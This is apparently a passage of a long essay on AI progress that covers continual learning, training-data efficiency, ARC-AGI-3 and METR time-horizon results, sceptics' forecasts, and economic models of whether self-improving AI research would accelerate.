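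In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues trained a language model on new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. After ordinary training, its score on those questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, the score fell by 71%. Lin's group instead gave the model a large table of memory slots. Each input activates only a few slots, and the group updated only those that the new facts activated unusually strongly. The model learned as many new facts, and its score on the general-knowledge questions fell by just 11%. That is a big improvement, but a model that learned every day for a year would still forget too much if it lost around 11% each time.

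Other methods change how a model learns from its own work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, quotes the start-up Noeri on two of them. Test-time training adjusts the model's weights while it is working on a problem. Self-distillation trains the model on its own output. In one version, the model answers a question given a worked example, then is trained to give the same answer without the example. Because the model produced that answer itself, training is less likely to disrupt what it has already learned. Noeri says its models learn from each mistake and solve hard problems in far fewer attempts. These are claims about its own research, and a convincing test would have to follow a large model through months of real work.

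Developers mostly leave a model's weights unchanged and supply the missing memory as text. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, now often hundreds of thousands of tokens. Models adapt well to what is in the window. For example, a good model given the rules of an invented card game can usually play by them immediately. When the record of the work outgrows the window, the program running the model can drop the oldest part, or it can have the model write a summary and continue from that, which developers call compaction. An agent can also save notes to files and search them weeks later.

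So the recruit now arrives each morning with notes from the day before. How much these help depends on the work. Notes preserve facts, instructions and decisions, but much of what an experienced worker has learned is hard to write down. A surgeon with perfect notes on a thousand operations, but no memory of performing them, would not be as good as one who remembered. Developers can partly make up for this by training the next model on records of the last one's work, so that the product line learns from experience a few months late, even though no single model does.

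### How much text a child needs

Recordings of American families suggest that young children hear roughly 12,000 words a day from adults, or about 4.5 million a year. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times the upper limit of that estimate.

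Riemer and Peter say a model trains on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, which, if anything, is an underestimate. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over seventy years would get through about three billion words. Llama 3's training text would take that reader about 3,600 lifetimes to read.

Some of the difference comes from what each has to learn. The 13-year-old speaks one or two languages and knows a little about the world, while the model can discuss tax law in Portuguese. LeCun objects that counting words ignores most of what a child takes in. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about ten bytes a second, for a total of roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. That is fifty times as much data as a training set of 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each. He concludes that text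 alone provides too little information for human-level intelligence.

But by the same figure, a child also learns from an enormous amount of data, which makes her learning look less efficient. Most of that data is highly repetitive, though, and she can't need all of it to learn to speak, because children born blind acquire language at close to the normal pace. Vision may well explain how people learn about objects such as cups and staircases, but it does not explain how they learn so much grammar from so few sentences.

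Experiments with small training sets suggest that machines can learn grammar without trillions of words. In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, entrants trained models on at most 100 million words. According to the organisers, the winning designs outperformed models trained on trillions. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding, where a small model can do well without much knowledge of the world, and the winners went through the same text many times. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. When asked to match a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures, the network chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

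Work on larger models has reduced the amount of text needed, but by far less than the gap. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how well one could train on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. They repeated the data, penalised large weights much more heavily than usual and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that their best recipe would need about a fifth as much text as a standard one for the same result. Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about seven improvements of that size, each multiplying the last, and nobody has identified that many.

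People also don't start from nothing. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, which is far too little to store a library but enough to encode a good deal about how to learn. Pre-training may do a similar job for a language model. It takes an enormous amount of text, but developers can manage that as long as there is text left to train on. The model then has to learn each new task from what a user tells it or what it can find out by trial. This second kind of learning matters more for human-level AI, and one test compares it directly with people's.

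### Unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, a software engineer, published the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the series, reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. They then rose quickly, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, made harder ones.

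ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid and a few possible actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that each game in the preview version had eight to ten levels and that every new level added mechanics, so players had to keep learning. The games require no language or general knowledge beyond basic notions such as what an object is. One is a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols.

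The foundation scores a system on how far it gets and how many actions it takes. A program that tries every possible move may finish a level but will score badly. To set a standard, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the previous year's competition, presents this as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

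When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. The accompanying paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), called it the only unsaturated benchmark of general agentic intelligence. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* later announced a record of 1.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another.

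A harness is the program that connects the model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains how much it matters. OpenAI's models write out private reasoning before they act. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had to work out the game afresh on each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older text instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output.

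ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. With its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's summaries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that the foundation keeps from the public, for each setting of how much the model reasons:

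| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 34 points higher with its reasoning turned off and the second harness than at full effort with the first. Many news reports, including The Next Web's, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness as Sol, still eight times Sol's score.

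The Standard harness is fairer for comparing one company's model with another's, but the higher figure seems more relevant to whether software can learn an unfamiliar game, because human testers did not have to forget their reasoning after every move. Although people can solve every game, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only about 48% on the public set, so 62.7% is not as far below human performance as it looks.

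The efficiency result is the most difficult one for sceptics. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. It also found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept track of each game's objects, rules and planned moves in its own compact algebraic shorthand. So a system that needed a vast amount of data to train can then learn a new game from less experience than people need.

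Astra's results on these games don't show that it learns as people do in general. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize says that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra has reached human-level intelligence. ARC Prize doesn't say how much practice on similar games in training may have helped, and the paper that introduced the test warned that developers' training data had come to target earlier versions. The notes and summaries last for only one game, so a high score isn't evidence of continual learning.

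Cost is a smaller objection, because a machine that can learn is evidence against the claim that machines can't, even if it is expensive to run. The best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if the hidden set still had the 55 games it had when Anthropic's model was tested on it. The foundation paid human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. But the price of a given level of performance has tended to fall quickly.

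### Reliability and the length of tasks

Much of the work that people are paid for takes days or months, and one mistake along the way can ruin it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures how long a task models can manage. Its researchers collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. They pay skilled people to attempt the tasks and record how long the successful attempts take. Then they run an AI agent on each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they fit a logistic curve to the agent's results, which one can write as

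*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the person did.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR's original figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The 80% horizon is shorter partly because longer tasks contain more steps that can go wrong. If an agent had the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, as the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50%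 horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5.

The real figure is lower because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon of two hours does not mean that the model has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. Many of its failures are on the same tasks each time, and a user who learned which tasks it could do might get more dependable work from it than the 80% figure suggests.

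Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* after METR's chart reached about sixteen hours in May 2026. His main complaint is that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and he would like to see the curves at 95% and 99%. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the answer. The formula gives a rough estimate: GPT-5's two horizons imply that *k* is about 0.8, which would put its 99% horizon at around half a minute. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it shows how differently the same model can look to someone who wants a draft and someone who wants to leave the model to work unsupervised.

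Whether unreliability is a barrier or a delay depends on how the horizons grow. METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability, and expects the same at higher levels. GPT-5's 80% horizon is about two and a half doublings behind its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about eight behind. If horizons double every four months, models would be 80% reliable in about ten months on tasks they now complete half the time, and 99% reliable in under three years. Marcus is right that nobody knows whether these trends will continue, but on the available data unreliability looks more like a delay than a barrier.

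The doubling time is itself uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new set of tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for some recent ones. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI system. Fithian reports that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and the models of early 2025, at about an hour, was therefore easier to achieve than later growth, which lies entirely above that range.

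The most recent figures are the least reliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, using estimates for the rest. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, fails half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that the confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Since May, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

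That noise does not mean progress has stalled. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that figure literally, but she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts felt much too conservative.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that they are contrived and that METR's human times come from a small and biased sample of its staff's peers. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a model that can debug a complex system when the job would take a person a working day can do something its predecessors could not. But METR's researchers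 acknowledge much of his criticism of the tasks. None involves working with other agents, few penalise mistakes, and AI agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks part of it.

The human comparison also leaves out the disadvantage that Bostrom described, because METR compares the model with someone who has little or no prior knowledge of the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. After a hundred days, that person would know the code and the customers, while the model would have to rely on its notes.

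Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's data would predict. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is well short of a 50% horizon of sixteen hours. Staff choose which tasks to delegate, and may delegate harder ones as the models improve, so the figure is an imperfect measure too. But it is hard to explain so wide a gap by the choice of tasks alone.

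METR has since tried to test messier work by adding longer and more open-ended tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

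This pattern fits how developers train the models. Programs can automatically check code and proofs, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because the result may take a year and people may still disagree about it. It is not yet known how far skill at automatically checkable tasks carries over to other work.

Consistency remains a problem even where answers are clear. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would correspond to 91% accuracy on each attempt, and a human analyst with that accuracy would need someone to check her work.

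### The sceptics' predictions

LeCun still holds that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a mind needs a model of the physical world that predicts the consequences of actions in outline, rather than the next word or pixel. He thinks it can learn this model mostly from video and from acting. His remark about teenagers learning to drive in twenty hours is part of this argument. The ARC-AGI-3 result weakens the general claim that language models can't learn quickly in a strange environment, but a grid game is very different from driving in traffic, so the result does little to rebut his argument about the physical world.

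His more specific predictions have fared badly. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it from text. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. He also argued that errors must accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for a thousand tokens and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand. Models now write far longer chains of reasoning that end in correct proofs. The formula is valid only if a model can never recover from a mistake, and models often notice and correct their own.

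Marcus has been more careful, and his position has changed less. He doubts that a singularity will come this decade, and argues that much of the recent progress came from symbolic tools such as code interpreters and verifiers rather than from larger networks. He sees this as support for his long-held view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. His case is good for coding but weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because Astra had a code interpreter only in a separate experiment, and its 96.7% score with reasoning turned off depended on memory, not on external software that worked out the answer. Even if he is right about the cause, a combined system that matched people would still be human-level AI.

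In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The proof task now looks close, given how much recent mathematics AI systems have produced in Lean, though handling arbitrary proofs is a demanding standard. Cooking in any kitchen remains a long way off. Marcus was still using the film example in May 2026, when he doubted that Anthropic's newest model could watch an unfamiliar film and sensibly discuss the plot.

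Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, is a milder sceptic. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human-level AI was about a decade away, partly because one can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. He was also dismissive of coding agents, but by February 2026 he had changed his mind, writing that they had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since. He has said less to revise his other doubts.

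Karpathy concluded from his years working on self-driving cars that each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. METR's curve has the same property. With GPT-5's numbers, requiring one more nine shortens the time horizon by a factor of about seventeen, or four doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months, each nine would take about sixteen months to achieve, provided the trend held for tasks whose results a program cannot check.

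## Whether self-improving software would speed up or slow down

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Even if someone builds that machine, the explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. In most fields of research, each advance has taken more effort than the one before. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) bases his argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* on this pattern. He grants for the sake of argument that software may approach human intelligence, and disputes only how fast it would improve from there.

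### How fast an explosion would have to be

Exponential growth means rising by the same percentage every year, which can be slower than the term suggests. Thorstad calculates that if machine intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

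Growth in Bostrom's model is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Walsh gives the function 1/(1 − *t*) as an example. It equals 1 when *t* is 0, 2 when *t* is ½, 4 when *t* is ¾ and 8 when *t* is ⅞. Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, and at *t* = 1 the function has no finite value.

Hyperbolas have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population growth, which implied an infinite number of people by 2026. Thorstad cites this to warn that a period of accelerating growth is not evidence that the acceleration will last. But hardly anyone expects the curve for AI to reach infinity. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a hyperbola that fits only briefly can still cover an enormous range of capabilities,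 because so much of the rise happens near the end.

The usual argument for hyperbolic growth starts from computer speed. Suppose that speed doubles after every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next one takes a year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings happen within four years. This argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) calls it the most compelling argument for a singularity, although he expects the laws of physics to prevent a literal one.

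### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad denies that self-improving software would speed up. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, according to a 2020 review by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because the industry put in vastly more money and people. Thorstad thinks replacing the people with software wouldn't help, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

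The chip figure is less discouraging than it looks, though. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, so the eighteen-fold increase in research effort works out to about 14% more effort per doubling. If each doubling had also doubled the research workforce, chip progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. This didn't happen because chips were not doing the research. Self-improving software would do its own research, and whether progress sped up would depend on whether the software's contribution grew faster than the difficulty of the work.

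Thorstad also argues that adding computing power increases intelligence much less than proportionally. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

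That finding depends on the scale. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so a program whose rating rises by the same amount each year is improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Walsh raised the same quibble about intelligence in general, that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. For self-improvement, the relevant quantity is how much research a machine does, which researchers could in principle measure without settling how intelligent it is.

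Thorstad's criticism of the positive case is stronger. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that a more intelligent system would be proportionally better at designing intelligent systems, citing as evidence that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of improvement.

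### Doing a task and learning to do it better

Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that a runaway increase in intelligence would follow. One of his arguments, adapted from a remark of Vinge's, is that faster hardware alone does not produce intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. This is a good reply to predictions extrapolated from chip speeds. It has less force if the software is already a competent researcher, because making it work ten times as fast would then be very useful.

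He also denies that improvement must take off once software reaches human intelligence. There may be a tipping point, but nobody has shown that it lies at our level, or that we are intelligent enough to build something that reaches it. Later mathematical models of self-improvement support him on this point. In these models, acceleration depends on how strongly AI affects its own development, and software could match people without having a strong enough effect to cause acceleration.

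Walsh argues that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns it, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech by 2016, but people had made those improvements. This no longer describes AI accurately, since AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. The distinction still matters, because a program may write code very well without being able to identify what would make a better learning algorithm.

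Walsh's last point is that a system could improve itself forever and still gain little. If its ability starts at 1 and grows by ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on, it never reaches 2. If its ability instead grew by 50% each round, it would be about 58 times greater after ten rounds. Which case software more closely resembles depends on quantities that economists have recently tried to estimate.

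### When feedback accelerates progress

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the condition under which AI progress would keep speeding up without more people or hardware. They start with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises when developers need less compute to train a model to a given standard. Matching GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took about 700 times less compute by 2026, so *A* rose about 700-fold on that measure.

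Let *I* be the amount by which researchers improve *A* in a year. The growth rate is then *I*/*A*. For progress to accelerate, this ratio has to rise as *A* rises, so a 1% increase in *A* must increase *I* by more than 1%.

Efficiency affects later improvement in two ways. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder to find. The elasticity *s* measures this self-feedback, as the percentage change in *I* when *A* rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. Better algorithms also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find improvements faster. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by *q*%, and a 1% rise in capability raises *I* by *p*%, this route adds *p* × *q*. Progress therefore accelerates when

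*s* + *p* × *q* > 1.

With the invented values *s* = 0.2, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises yearly improvement by only 0.76%, so the growth rate falls and each doubling of efficiency takes about 18% longer than the one before. If AI is more useful to researchers and *p* is 1.2, the total is 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.7 = 1.04, and the growth rate rises.

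Progress would accelerate very gently, however. At 1.04, each doubling of efficiency would take about 3% less time than the last, so efficiency would have to double 83 times, an increase of about 10²⁵-fold, before progress was ten times as fast. No algorithm has that much room for improvement. Passing the threshold is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion driven by software alone. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, even for a machine that does all the research itself.

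Thorstad is right that *s* is well below 1 in most industries, and Cunningham and colleagues cite historical studies that find the same for software. That would answer the question if AI had no part in its own development. If it does have a part, the outcome depends on *p* × *q*, and we can learn little about that from the history of drugs and chips.

The elasticities can also change as AI improves. Thorstad observes that if a tenth of a process cannot speed up, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Cunningham and colleagues build a similar limit into one of their models, in which training relies on two algorithms but AI can improve only one. If both initially use the same amount of resources, improving one until it uses none only halves the total. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the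 other algorithm too.

One experiment suggests that AI systems may also run out of ideas sooner than people. METR paid for AI agents to look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. The experiment was a single run on a single task. If the result holds more widely, Thorstad is wrong that it makes no difference whether people or AI systems search for ideas, but the difference supports the sceptics.

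Acceleration might also remain confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most economic work requires, and their condition includes only the narrow ones. AI could keep improving at optimising training code while remaining mediocre at running a hospital, for example. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not help where there is no clear way to score the results, which is where current systems are weakest.

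### Where current systems stand

To apply the condition to existing AI, Cunningham and colleagues split *p* into two effects. A more capable AI adds to total research effort, which includes people, experiments and the AI's own work. Let *u* be the percentage it adds when capability rises by 1%. Research effort then produces improvements, with an elasticity of λ. Putting *p* = λ × *u* into the condition and rearranging gives

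λ/(1 − *s*) × *u* × *q* > 1.

The first term, λ/(1 − *s*), is the returns to research effort, or *r*. When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes *r* equal to 1.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. It defines capability as the exponential of that score, so one more point always means the same proportional gain. On this scale *q* is about 6.5, and tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The condition then requires *u* to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

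If *r* equals 1, research effort has to triple every year for efficiency to keep tripling. The year's seven points, at 15% each, multiply research effort by about 2.7, so AI supplies nearly all the extra effort needed for steady progress. A rate much above 15% per point would make progress accelerate.

The estimate of the actual figure is rougher. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher. In a survey between the two releases, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

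Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research takes a lot of compute for experiments as well as their labour. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to 2% to 4% per point.

But the average may hide a recent change. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first eight points had no effect on productivity and the last eight multiplied it by four. Each of the last eight would then have raised productivity by 19%, and AI would already have crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing.

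The threshold is also uncertain. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a study of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from text. A more recent estimate, which covers all of AI development, is that efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research effort still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. But companies have begun to use far more compute to run AI researchers, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the paper assumes. That would lower *r* and raise the threshold.

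In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure is decent evidence that AI was not yet speeding up its own progress unaided, on average, since early 2025, but it is weak evidence of how long that will remain true.

The speed of progress is not a reliable sign either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a closely related threshold, based on a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. More money and people can make AI progress very fast without changing this number, and the number can pass 1 well before anyone notices an acceleration.

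Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can pass the threshold even if none would alone. Suppose two identical companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements. If both improve by the same amount in one cycle, each improves by 1.1 times that amount in the next. These numbers are invented too, but AI companies do copy one another's published methods and hire one another's staff, so an estimate based on one company may leave out part of the feedback.

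### What happens if AI does all the research

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept that AI has not yet reached the threshold. Their group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, is more concerned with what would happen once AI did all AI research.

The workforce would be large. OpenAI can generate around 10¹³ tokens a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in the time a person would work in a day. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's. It also treats all researchers as equal, though Chan and colleagues concede that vast numbers of mediocre researchers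 may be unable to replace one genius. Their concession is close to Walsh's point about the dog.

The condition for acceleration is simpler under full automation. Chan and colleagues assume that the AI workforce grows in proportion to software quality, *A*. If *A* doubles, so does the workforce, which multiplies yearly improvement by 2 to the power λ. Problems also get harder, which divides the growth rate by 2 to the power β, where β is 1 − *s*. The growth rate therefore changes by a factor of 2 to the power (λ − β). It rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

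In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that with the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the previous one. If the first took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

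This is the strongest quantitative evidence against Thorstad, but the estimates are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. This count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas were useful, and includes people who contributed little.

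The average value of λ is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. The standard economic model, as Ord describes it, sets λ at 1 or below, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The odd value doesn't necessarily undermine the estimate of *r*, since steady growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. But it does affect the timing. With the same *r* and λ set at 1, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

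Another difficulty is the assumption that the workforce grows in proportion to *A*. This is reasonable if better software reduces the compute needed to run AI, because the same computers can then run proportionally more researchers. If better software reduces the compute needed to train AI, the result is a more capable system rather than more copies of it. Chan and colleagues say it is potentially questionable to treat a doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of researchers, yet the available estimates of *r* for AI are based on training efficiency.

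Some omissions may make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training and leave out later training and the programs that let models use tools, both of which have improved a great deal. More capable systems might also contribute more to research than a simple count of researchers implies. *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

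All these estimates come from a period when companies were also buying far more compute every year. The calculation assumes that research labour could have produced the same improvements without the extra compute.

### Whether more researchers can replace more experiments

AI researchers rarely know in advance which ideas will work, so they train models to find out. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other preliminary training, and the rest for the final training of the models it released. A company that acquired millions of automated researchers overnight would still have the same number of chips to test their ideas on.

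How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for compute. More thought might let researchers choose better experiments, run smaller ones or find more in the results. Economists describe the possibilities with a formula for research effort *R*, such as

*R* = [(*L*ᵖ + *E*ᵖ)/2]^(1/*p*),

where *L* is labour, *E* is compute for experiments and *p* is now a number that sets how easily one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − *p*). It measures how strongly a company changes its mix of labour and compute when their relative price changes.

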